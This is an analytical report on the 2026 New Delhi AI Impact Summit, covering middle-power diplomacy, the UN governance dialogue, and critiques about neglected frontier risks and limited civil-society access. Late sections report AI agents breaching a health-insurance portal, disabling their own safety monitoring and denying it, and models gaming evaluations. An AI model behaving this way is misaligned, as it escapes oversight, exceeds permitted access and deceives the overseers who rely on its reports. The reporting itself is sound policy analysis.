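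Macron presented the French and Indian approaches as complementary. India had chosen small models that do specific tasks and can run on a phone, while Europe had invested in large ones, such as those of the French developer Mistral. He also promoted French electricity, which is mostly nuclear. France exported 90 terawatt-hours of low-carbon power in 2025, roughly what ten one-gigawatt data centres would use in a year. He called for cooperation with American companies on the basis of "mutual respect and independence".

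Macron's most specific request concerned protecting children online. France was preparing to ban social networks for children under 15, and he named Greece and Spain as partners in a "coalition" on the issue. He told Modi he knew India would join. He also promised to make AI a main theme of a summit on Africa that France and Kenya would host in Nairobi in May.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, represented the EU. She said that governments could not ignore the safety and security of society, according to NDTV's *Safety, Security Of Society Can't Be Ignored*, and she praised India's digital payment system as something Europe could learn from. But her announcements were mostly about Europe's own industry. That week the Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to develop large European models, and an office in India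 to connect European employers with Indian IT workers. The office could bring Indians well-paid jobs, but engineers who move to Europe would no longer be available to build models in India.

### The case for the middle powers

The middle powers' case for working together starts with compute. The United States and China have about 85 per cent of it, so everyone else must share the remainder or rent from abroad. A foreign supplier, or its government, can cut off a service that hospitals, banks and ministries rely on. Even an unspoken threat to do so gives leverage in a trade dispute, and that leverage grows as the renting country adopts more AI.

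Perrigo found many delegates discussing this fear. President Trump had recently threatened to take Greenland by force and cast doubt on the NATO alliance. American allies were rethinking their dependence on the United States for technology as well as defence.

Few middle powers could afford to replace American suppliers alone. Macron mentioned the common claim that a country needs $400 billion to compete in AI. But middle powers have different strengths, and he pointed to a partnership that India and the United Arab Emirates had announced the week before. India contributes engineers and cheap models, and the Emirates contribute capital and infrastructure. France is sharing a new supercomputer with the Netherlands and Greece for similar reasons. Such partners would need only a fallback good enough to keep essential services running after a cutoff, and a model well behind the best American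 ones might do.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said everyone who runs AI should have access to its "on and off button", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Mistral’s Mensch Pitches Open-Source AI as Key to Digital Sovereignty*. He also warned that a few technology giants could gain too much geopolitical leverage and urged countries to develop their own infrastructure, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument, because Mistral sells itself as the independent alternative, but running open weights on its own servers does give a country that control.

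The danger proved real four months later, on 12 June 2026, when the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government was worried about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Anthropic called the risks minor and said that rival models had them too. DW reported that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees and that the company suspended access worldwide in response. The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

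The order made no exception for allies. Bergen and Nussbaum wrote in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that it gave world leaders "another reason to panic" about their place in the technology race. The order probably did little immediate damage, since the models were only days old and few essential services can have depended on them. A similar order against a model that hospitals had used for two years would be much more serious.

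In the House of Lords on 23 June, Lord Markham asked how Britain would keep reliable access to such models. The technology minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the government was building "sovereign capability" in areas where Britain is strong, such as AI hardware, and supporting British developers of non-language frontier models, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She did not say what Britain would do if it lost access to the American language models that its companies and ministries use.

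Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubts that the middle powers can achieve much. He told Perrigo that companies in the United States, and to a lesser extent China, build nearly all frontier systems, so the two governments have little need to consult others. This is a strong objection to the hope that middle powers could write global rules together, but a weaker one to building a fallback, which they could do without either superpower's consent, though they would still need to buy chips.

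### What came of it

The summit does not appear to have produced a middle-power bloc with its own money or shared computing. Governments formed or extended smaller partnerships instead. India, Canada and Singapore set up the science network. France, India and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, launched an international challenge for sustainable AI models, and the separate Coalition for Sustainable AI reached more than 200 supporters. These projects are useful, but none would give a country a substitute if it lost access to an American model.

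The countries' aims also differed. France had a large developer looking for customers, the EU wanted Indian engineers, and India wanted foreign capital, advanced chips and its own models. India joined the American-led Pax Silica the day after Macron's speech. The Emirates, which Macron had given as an example of a partner for both India and France, later signed that alliance's San Francisco Declaration, as did Britain and Japan. Most of these governments could get chips faster through closer ties with Washington than through a joint project that did not yet exist.

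The June order may have strengthened the case for such a project, but it also showed how much allies stood to lose by annoying the United States.

### Britain's change of position

Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, led the British delegation. They argued that AI could improve public services and create jobs, according to the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026). They brought three projects from a £58 million development programme: a hub to make AI work in 40 African languages, an observatory for responsible AI in Asia, and a computing centre at the University of Cape Town, which Canada also supports. South Africa therefore gained some compute from the summit even though it did not endorse the declaration.

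Twycross (2025), answering for the government in the Lords, said Britain had stayed out of the Paris statement because the text was unclear on global governance and weak on national security. Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, added that Britain had worked hard on the wording but could not reach agreement on all of it.

The British government seems to have given no reason for endorsing the New Delhi text. When a member of the Lords asked about international cooperation on AI, Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned the summit and Lammy's role but not the declaration.

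Narayan's account of the summit suggests that British priorities had changed. Days after his return, he told a parliamentary committee that the talks at Bletchley Park had been "very insular" and concerned with abstract, long-term questions. He said the discussion in India was closer to people's daily lives and called this a "very helpful shift", according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He gave child safety and violence against women as examples of risks that people face now. He therefore had little reason to hold out for stronger language on frontier AI.

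The American endorsement may also have mattered. At the same hearing, Lord Rook raised rumours that Britain was tying itself to the United States to get a technology deal. Narayan replied that he had also met ministers from Australia, France and Norway in New Delhi. He pointed out that Britain still provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report and has set up a fund with partner countries for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Britain was therefore continuing its safety work, but no longer expected the summit's declaration to advance it.

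### Brazil, Canada, Switzerland and Africa

Brazil was one of the few large countries to send its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. His presence gave India the support of another big democracy from the Global South. Other leaders present included those of Spain, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026).

Canada and Switzerland had more influence through the working groups they helped lead than in the leaders' sessions. Switzerland also had to prepare the next summit, which gave it a reason to stay on good terms with every side.

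African governments wanted affordable compute and tools in their own languages, but much of what they were offered came from Europe. Macron argued that the continent with the youngest population "deserves the best digital tools", and Britain was paying for the language hub and the Cape Town centre. An African government that relies on British grants for its compute does not control its supply, even if Britain is a friendlier supplier than most. Kenya, which endorsed the declaration, had some influence over what came next as co-host of the Nairobi summit.

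### China's small delegation

Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, represented China, accompanied by officials from the foreign ministry and the Chinese embassy. He presented President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative at the plenary on 19 February, according to I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing that sent experts to the summit. Chen said that AI brings risks as well as opportunities and that countries must deal with them together. He promised support for AI in the Global South and for a UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity.

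Few other Chinese participants attended. Perrigo described China as "all but absent", and one participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent". The simplest explanation is the Lunar New Year, when many Chinese researchers and executives would have been at home, and this makes a deliberate snub less likely. Before the summit, India's consul general in Shanghai called China's decision to take part a sign of "growing positive momentum" between the two countries, following Modi's visit to China in August 2025, according to NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy*.

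China did not send a large delegation, but it had also done work before the summit that let it influence the text. Liang Zheng, the Tsinghua institute's vice dean, was the Chinese expert in the working group on resilience and efficiency. I-AIIG reports that he joined several rounds of consultations and made detailed recommendations on the group's products and the summit's final documents. His colleague Wang Jingyu took part in a dialogue on the science of frontier AI safety that Brookings helped to host.

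China does not appear to have explained its endorsement, but it had little to dislike in the declaration, which respects national sovereignty, favours open-source applications and cheaper access, and sets no rules for Chinese developers. Refusing would have annoyed India just as relations were improving, and left China outside a statement that most of its rivals had endorsed. The United States had similar reasons to accept the text, even though Chen wanted a larger UN role and Kratsios did not.

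### The United Nations

António Guterres told the opening ceremony that a handful of countries must not decide the future of AI, and that the world must not leave it to "the whims of a few billionaires". In Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, he asked governments and companies to support three things:

- **A scientific panel.** The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Guterres announced that its 40 members were now in place.
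- **A Global Dialogue on AI Governance.** All countries can take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society. Guterres wanted it to make progress on common safety measures, so that a system that meets one country's requirements could more easily meet another's.
- **A Global Fund on AI.** It would spend $3 billion on skills, data and affordable compute in developing countries.

Guterres did not say who would pay this sum. It is small by the industry's standards, equal to about 1.5 per cent of the more than $200 billion of investment that companies announced around the summit. Divided equally among 130 developing countries, it would give each about $23 million, enough for training and a modest computing cluster but far too little for a frontier model.

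He said that the discussions in New Delhi would "culminate in" the Global Dialogue, but the two processes are formally separate. The dialogue's co-chairs held one of their consultations alongside the summit. The declaration refers only to "existing international and other initiatives" and does not mention the United Nations, the panel, the dialogue or the fund. This omission probably made the text easier for the United States to endorse.

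| | AI summits | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Britain's 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park | A General Assembly resolution |
| Organiser | A different host country each time | Co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia |
| Participants | Those the host invites | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| Next meeting | Geneva, June 2027 | New York, May 2027 |

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its themes were AI's social and economic effects, the gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights, according to ANI's *India Leads at UN's First Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). India's foreign ministry said the dialogue would receive the scientific panel's annual report, which the ministry called the first independent scientific assessment of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks.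 Britain makes a similar claim for the older International AI Safety Report.

India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told the meeting that the dialogue had to take place at the United Nations, and called it "not merely a forum but a deciding forum", IANS reported. This put India at odds with Washington less than five months after India joined Pax Silica. Singh also said that the New Delhi summit had reflected the principles of human oversight, human rights and preventing misuse. Guterres and some other speakers there defended those principles, but the declaration contains none of them.

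The dialogue can bring governments together but cannot bind them, so "deciding forum" overstates its powers. Its main advantage over the summits is that every UN member has a place by right, including the many that did not attend in New Delhi. But a universal forum is slower to agree on anything specific. The second dialogue meets in New York a month before Switzerland's summit, so the Swiss hosts will have some idea of how well it is working.

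## The case that frontier and catastrophic risk was pushed aside

Governments began this series of summits to respond together to threats from advanced AI. Some people who work on those threats think governments neglected that task in New Delhi. Yoshua Bengio has assembled much of the evidence on the risks, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains why companies cannot limit them alone. Mark Brakel, policy director of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, complains that the summit's official outcome omitted those risks.

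### The argument

They start from the claim that the worst risks from AI cross borders. A pathogen designed with AI's help could cause a pandemic, and a hacker can attack a hospital on another continent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, so one company's decision can affect every country. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a large cyberattack in which AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (2026), Imane Bello urged the organisers to brief senior officials on the attack behind closed doors.

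Russell argues that competition stops companies from limiting these risks on their own. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports his belief that the head of every leading AI company wants to "disarm", but that any who did so alone would lose ground to competitors and then lose their job. For example, a company that spent an extra six months testing a model would lose customers to a rival that did not. A government can solve this problem at home by requiring every company to test, but it cannot bind foreign companies, and it may not want to slow its own industry while foreign competitors carry on. Governments therefore have to act together. Russell called it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with everyone's lives.

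It is less clear that so many governments need to take part. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, so those two governments could remove much of the danger by making a deal with each other. But they may never reach one, and other countries would also suffer if the deal were weak. Bengio, speaking about dependence on foreign AI, told Nolan that he did not want a world with "two hegemons who each control part of the world".

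The critics also point to the summits' original purpose. Singh and colleagues recount that governments and companies agreed at Bletchley Park that states would test the next generation of models before release. Leaders there also commissioned the research that became the International AI Safety Report, and several countries set up AI safety institutes.

The New Delhi summit added nothing comparable. Brakel told Nolan that people had discussed many risks, including loss of control, "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome". Neither the declaration nor the companies' pledges mention loss of control.

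The day before the summit opened, the Future of Life Institute published a list of requests. Bello wanted governments to commit to measures against extreme risks, including loss of control and AI that helps people make weapons, and to obtain safety guarantees from developers. The declaration contains neither. She also asked for more frequent summits, because AI was developing too fast for a yearly meeting, but they have become less frequent. The gap was about six months between Bletchley Park and Seoul, nine before Paris and twelve before New Delhi, and it will be sixteen before Geneva.

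Bello had also expected an action plan for a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded research centre that several countries would run together, like the particle physics laboratory in Geneva. The declaration does not mention one. Singh and colleagues later suggested that the Swiss hosts start discussions on a similar institution to audit AI models, so the idea probably made little progress in New Delhi.

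### References to safety in the four declarations

Singh and colleagues counted the references to AI safety in each summit's main declaration.

| Summit | References to AI safety | Endorsers | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU | China, India, Russia, Brazil, South Africa |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom |
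| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD | South Africa, Nigeria, Türkiye |

Their own table gives nine countries for Seoul, but the list beside it names ten. The New Delhi figure is the corrected one.

Word counts are a rough measure of how seriously governments took a subject. Some mentions may only be parts of names, such as "AI safety institute", and a declaration could address a danger without using the counted word. The New Delhi declaration, however, does not mention any severe risk, even in other words.

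The largest fall came between Seoul and Paris, a year before India's summit, so India continued a change that was already well under way. Soon after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### What the speakers said

The heads of the AI companies spoke more openly about severe risk than the governments did in the declaration. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, though he accepted that he could be wrong. He meant systems that would run a large company better than any executive and do better research than the best scientists. He warned that freely available biological models could help people create new pathogens. He said the world needed safeguards "urgently" and might need something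 like the International Atomic Energy Agency to coordinate countries and respond quickly, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). The next day Kratsios, representing the American government, rejected global governance of AI altogether.

Altman's main remedy was still wide access to AI. He argued that sharing control means accepting that some things will go wrong, to avoid a single disaster in which one company or country controls everything. This argument fits India's case for diffusion much better than Russell's case for restraint. It also fits OpenAI's commercial interests, since the company had just reported more than 100 million weekly users in India.

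Dario Amodei of Anthropic listed three worries: AI models that act on their own in harmful ways, misuse by individuals and governments, and job losses. He offered to work with India on testing models for safety and security risks but saw a "particularly strong opportunity" in studying AI's economic effects, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026). Much of his short speech was about Anthropic's new office and partnerships in India.

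Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind recalled that the summit series had begun at Bletchley Park, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis*. He said during the summit that reducing some of AI's risks would take international cooperation. He thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks, could arrive within five years. Perrigo notes that in 2025 Hassabis had given a range of five to ten years.

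These warnings may have had less effect than the speakers' fame would suggest. Perrigo reports that the three men spoke to a hall more than half empty, because entry was restricted on Thursday, and that they mostly praised India's potential. A warning that a product may soon outthink everyone can also work as advertising, though Altman's request for rules that would bind his own company is harder to explain that way.

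Guterres was one of the most direct political speakers. On 20 February he told a session on science and AI governance, "We are barrelling into the unknown", and said that innovation was moving faster than people's ability to understand it, as LatestLY (2026) reported. Chen Jiachang, the head of the Chinese delegation, had also said that countries must deal with AI's risks together. These remarks could not have had much influence on the declaration, because the drafters had settled its wording by 10 February.

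### Side events on safety

Researchers and officials discussed severe risk in some detail at smaller meetings. In November 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) and two Indian think tanks held a closed dialogue in New Delhi called "Science, Safety and Society". Russell and Ajay Sood, the Indian government's principal scientific adviser, attended. MeitY made the dialogue an official pre-summit event, so the host ministry evidently did not want to exclude the subject entirely.

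AI Safety Connect, The Future Society, the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communications Governance joined discussions on safety and evaluation during the summit, according to Brookings. A recurring problem was that the newest models get nearly full marks on existing tests, so those tests no longer show how capable a model is or what new dangers it brings. Participants found it easier to test how reliably a model does things it is already known to do.

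The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held a panel on a framework that AI developers use to report publicly on how they manage risks. The G7 had created the framework to support a voluntary code of conduct, and a second version was in preparation. Chinese and Western specialists could talk at the separate dialogue on frontier AI safety that a Tsinghua expert joined.

People who came to New Delhi to discuss catastrophic risk could therefore find others to discuss it with. But most of the groups that Brookings names are non-profits or research centres, which cannot make commitments on behalf of governments.

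### The second International AI Safety Report

The most thorough account of severe risk before the summit came from Bengio and colleagues, who published the second International AI Safety Report in early February. More than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, including China and India, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The main findings on severe risk were:

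- **Cyberattacks:** Criminals and groups linked to governments were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. It was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more.
- **Biological weapons:** In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. It was hard to tell how far the need for materials and equipment would still stop people.
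- **Loss of control:** This means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Systems at the time were not capable enough to cause this, but they were improving at relevant skills such as working independently.
- **Testing:** Models had become more likely to notice when someone was testing them and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers could therefore miss a dangerous ability before release.

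Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may adopt rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. They recommend combining several safeguards, since each one sometimes fails, but do not recommend particular policies. The governments in New Delhi therefore did not reject any policy proposal from their report when they left severe risk out of the declaration.

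*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* describes the summit as a shift away from "theoretical hazards". "Theoretical" was a fair description of loss of control in February, when the evidence came mostly from laboratory studies and theory, but cyberattacks were already a practical problem.

The report was not prominent at the summit, and Bengio had to present it by video link. In one of its forewords, Vaishnaw called safety and security "critical priorities" and said that India had "a key role in shaping global AI safety efforts". He also praised "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises to take a specific precaution if a model shows a specific dangerous ability. The declaration he announced less than three weeks later includes no such commitment and does not mention the report.

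Of the 29 countries that nominated experts to the panel, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the declaration. These 27 governments evidently saw nothing wrong with supporting a scientific report on severe risks and then a political text that ignores them. They may have thought that the two documents served different purposes. Bengio and colleagues had narrowed the second report to frontier risks, leaving out subjects such as bias and privacy, just as the summit's agenda moved away from frontier risks.

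The United States had supported the first report, in 2025, but not the second. Bengio said that American officials had commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department, the American partner for the first report, did not explain the decision. The administration may have disliked the content, since Kratsios attacked policies built on "speculative risks" two weeks later. It was also withdrawing from international commitments generally, and had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January. The second report was still published, but the main international account of what AI products might do no longer had the support of the country with most of the leading developers.

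### Whether "security" and "trust" cover the same ground

India's defenders reply that the declaration replaced the word "safety" without dropping the subject. Singh and colleagues write that India broadened the earlier focus on safety to include security, and tied public trust to the benefits of AI. The renamed institutes in Britain and the United States give this some support, because they work on catastrophic misuse under the heading of security. They now test models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which were among the main worries at Bletchley Park.

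"Security" fits other dangers less well. It usually means protection against hostile people, whereas a model might cause a disaster through a fault or by pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. A government could stretch the word to include this, but nothing in the declaration calls for this. The endorsers recognise the importance of "security in AI systems", which could mean no more than keeping hackers out of a chatbot. "Trust" is an even weaker substitute, because people often trust products that turn out to be dangerous.

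The change from "safety" to "security" would matter little if the endorsers had made specific promises about security. At Bletchley Park, governments and companies backed the language of safety with an agreement on testing. The New Delhi declaration has no equivalent for security, so the reply explains why the word "safety" is missing but not why the declaration lacks specific commitments.

### Whether technical bodies carried the work on

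Brookings offers a different defence, arguing that safety has become a practical matter of tests and standards and no longer depends on summit declarations. The American centre still convenes the international network of AI safety institutes, the OECD is revising its reporting framework, and the United Nations has a new scientific panel. Specialists may get more done in such bodies than leaders can at a short summit, and they can keep working when relations between their governments are bad.

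This is largely true, but the technical bodies depend on politics more than it suggests. The Bletchley Park summit led to several of the institutes and to the International AI Safety Report. A summit that ignores severe risk is unlikely to create the next such body or give the existing ones more power. The existing bodies mostly measure risks and share methods, and none of those Brookings describes can delay a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues found that pre-release testing was becoming less reliable, so the institutes may need more access to companies' models than voluntary cooperation provides.

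The institutes' membership is also narrow, and the Future of Life Institute describes their network as focused mainly on the Global North. Bello expected a Global South network on AI safety and evaluation to launch at the summit, led by the Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation. This would have fit India's argument that countries need the skills to judge imported AI for themselves. The declaration does not mention the Global South network, although the planned Trusted AI Commons has a related purpose.

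### Whether stronger language would have cost endorsements

A third defence is that India had to choose between a text about catastrophic risk and a text that nearly everyone would endorse. The American record, from the refusal in Paris to Kratsios's speech, makes this plausible. If the text had included a paragraph on loss of control, India would quite possibly have lost the American endorsement, and perhaps others.

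The United States, China and India had all endorsed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which refers to safety 15 times, so the major powers do not object to such language in principle. But the American government had changed by 2026, and India had to persuade the new one.

Willing governments could also have addressed severe risk in a separate text, like those from the working groups, and perhaps promised to warn each other about serious incidents. The main declaration need not have lost any signatories as a result. China might have signed the separate text too, given what Chen said about shared risks. None of India, Britain, France or the EU appears to have proposed such a text, so the responsibility is not the host's alone.

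Without the United States, a side agreement could not have controlled most frontier developers directly, but its members could still have put pressure on them as customers. Bello suggested that emerging economies jointly demand tests for catastrophic risk before a foreign company sells its models to them, and she put India's market at 900 million consumers. A company might withdraw from one small country to avoid such a test, but it would be much more reluctant to leave India. The danger for India is that American officials would treat the demand as a trade barrier while India also wants American chips.

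### Incidents since the summit

Events later in 2026 made the critics' concerns more concrete. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June one of the American company's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A promise in New Delhi to report such incidents across borders might have shortened the delay of about three months, though a voluntary promise might have made no difference.

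These incidents make it harder to call AI that acts against its developers' wishes a purely theoretical problem, though none was a catastrophe and they do not prove that one is coming. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Governments have responded mainly at home, Australia with plans for stricter rules and the United States with the voluntary White House accord. This supports Kratsios's view that governments can act without a global body. But Australia cannot inspect a model in California without the company's or Washington's cooperation, which is the kind of problem the summits were originally meant to solve.

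## The case that companies had too much influence and the public too little

Like the safety researchers, rights groups and competition advocates distrusted voluntary promises, but they worried more about the harm AI already does. They argued that people such as welfare claimants and low-paid data workers had almost no say in New Delhi, while the companies that sell AI could talk directly to heads of government.

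### Who could reach the leaders

Gupta (2026), a lawyer who founded the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, argued that the summit gave companies too much influence and the public too little. In *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, published in Tech Policy Press the day before the summit opened, he pointed out that chief executives would have their own roundtable with government leaders, while the programme offered nothing of similar standing to unions, human rights defenders or marginalised communities. In his view, this put companies on a par with sovereign states and let them negotiate any rules for AI directly with governments.

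Executives also spoke at the Leaders' Plenary, where the head of FedEx announced an investment of 100 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion) and the head of Adobe offered free AI tools to students, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary*. IndiaAI later published a "CEO Compendium" with the views of more than 100 industry leaders, which IndiaAI's *The Impact Agenda* calls a flagship product of the summit.

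*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers kept civil society groups out on the day of Modi's speech, so the groups could not reply in person. Security was a good reason to keep out a crowd, but the police could have screened a dozen union and rights leaders as easily as a dozen executives.

On the other days the programme was more mixed. Gupta counted 793 public events and found that government bodies helped to organise about 40 per cent of them, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35 per cent. This leaves roughly 200 for everyone else. Alanoca and Okolo report that the summit's only all-women panel was the last session of the last day, in a far-off room. On that panel, the former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson criticised the exclusion of civil society.

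Research groups seem to have argued publicly for workers more than unions did. In *Insights Document*, written before the summit, Mago and Tewari called for fair pay and social protection for the gig workers who label data for AI systems. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact Beyond Impact Lingo* (2026) recommends setting such workers' own stories against abstract talk about the "future of work". Unions had one indirect route into the summit through the International Labour Organization, which helped produce the playbook on AI and jobs.

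### Investment and voluntary rules

The critics think all this happened because India wanted the companies' money. *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (Sinha, 2026) argues that France and India both ran their summits as trade events, mainly to attract private investment in domestic AI. Sinha had hoped the series would become more like the UN climate conferences, where governments negotiate based on evidence and add to their commitments each time.

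A government that wants a company to build a data centre has a reason not to impose costly duties on it at the same time. Even leaders who criticise the industry have this incentive. Lula told the summit that it is "domination" when only a few control algorithms and digital infrastructure. *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) reports that he then met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and discussed his plan to attract data centres to Brazil.

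This evidence shows that companies had access and that governments had a motive to please them, but not that a company changed any particular decision. It also isn't wrong for a developing country to look for investors. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), a post from the maker of the Firefox browser, criticizes the big technology companies but finds India's pursuit of deals normal for a summit host.

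Amnesty International was more concerned with what the summits produce. In its *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026), Erika Guevara Rosas, a senior director, said that the meetings had advanced "soft governance instruments" while industry and government deepened their alliances. Soft instruments are principles and pledges that nobody can enforce. A company can keep the easy ones and drop the rest, and people harmed by its products cannot sue it for breaking them. Guevara Rosas wants binding rules that prohibit any technology incompatible with human rights. The declaration does not contain the term "human rights".

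### Market power and independent checks

Mozilla's main complaint was that the summit avoided market concentration, which Mozilla called an "elephant in the room". Companies often warn that regulation will put start-ups out of business. Mozilla asks whether a start-up has more to fear from the cost of compliance or from a few dominant firms that control what it needs. Competition authorities usually act only after a company has abused its position, and the case can take years, by which time the start-up may have closed or sold itself to the dominant firm. Mozilla therefore favours rules that apply before any abuse occurs, which a growing number of countries are considering.

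The Indian think tank CPPR says the summit had an "antitrust blind spot" and notes that Mozilla was one of the few organisations to hold a panel on competition. The hosts recognised the problem. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, said before the summit that AI must not become concentrated in a few places and corporations, according to AI Spectrum India's *India unveils vision for inclusive AI at India AI Impact Summit 2026*. His remedy was fairer access to compute, data and models. Competition advocates doubt that this is enough, and some fear that shared resources will mostly benefit companies that are already large.

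Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by several big technology companies, wanted independent checks on AI products. Its *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India’s AI Impact Summit* compares AI to a new house. The buyer cannot inspect the wiring herself, so she relies on building codes, licensed contractors and certified materials. AI has few such safeguards. Auditors lack accreditation and codes of conduct, too few customers demand an independent audit, and developers have little incentive to give outsiders access to their models. Poorer countries face further obstacles, including the cost of testing in many languages and the fear of diplomatic backlash.

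This proposal would help people who never attend a summit, because an honest auditor can find a fault whether or not the people it harms took part in the talks. Six companies have made some progress since February by agreeing to hire outside auditors under the White House accord.

### Welfare and surveillance in India

Amnesty also accused world leaders of praising India's technology while ignoring the harm it had done at home. Its best-documented example is Samagra Vedika, a welfare system in the southern state of Telangana. The system combines people's records from several government databases, and state officials use it to decide who qualifies for benefits, according to the Organization for World Peace's *India's AI Impact Summit and the Failure to Adequately Address AI Safety*. In 2024 Amnesty documented that automation in Telangana's public sector was excluding thousands of people from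 food, income and housing support.

A system like this can do harm by mismatching records. If the software confuses a poor widow with a car owner who has a similar name, she may appear too rich for subsidised food. She then has to prove she does not own the car, perhaps to an official who believes the computer over her. Combining records can also expose fraud and leave more money for people who qualify, but this does not help a family that has lost its rations by mistake.

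Telangana's state government is responsible for the system, not the national ministry that hosted the summit. But Gupta lists the state's IT department among the organisers of summit sessions, so the summit would have been a natural place to discuss what went wrong.

Amnesty's other main concern is surveillance. It investigated facial recognition in Hyderabad, Telangana's capital, in 2021 and says that India is expanding mass surveillance. JURIST's *India AI Summit draws criticism* (2026) warns that biased systems could do irreparable harm to communities that already face caste or religious discrimination. Concern about these harms extends beyond foreign campaigners to the Observer Research Foundation, a prominent Indian think tank cited in the article, which wants designers to build in protection for rights from the beginning.

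Gupta doubts that better wording in the summit's declaration would have solved such problems. When India chaired the G20 in 2023, the group adopted a framework for digital public infrastructure that included commitments on human rights and transparency. While it held the chair, India also passed a data protection law that lets the government exempt public bodies and, according to transparency campaigners, weakens the public's right to information. Campaigners could have cited a sentence on human rights in the summit's declaration, but a family in Telangana would still need a right that it could enforce in an Indian court.

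### How open the summit was

The organisers can reply that no earlier summit let in nearly as many people. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* describes the series as typically invitation-only, with the second day always reserved for closed talks between government and industry. Before the Paris summit, Amnesty International's *AI Action Summit must center enforceable regulation to AI driven harms* (2025) called civil society's part in the main agenda "wholly inadequate". India kept the closed day for leaders but opened much of the rest to the public.

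The government also consulted people beforehand. According to Northeast Herald's *Big tech, bigger diplomacy*, Krishnan said the working groups' themes came out of months of consultation, which included more than 600 responses from citizens on MyGov, a government website. That is about one response for every thousand recorded visits to the summit. Bansal (2026) adds in *What Is at Stake as Global Leaders Gather for India’s AI Summit* that the government had arranged nearly 500 preparatory events in six months.

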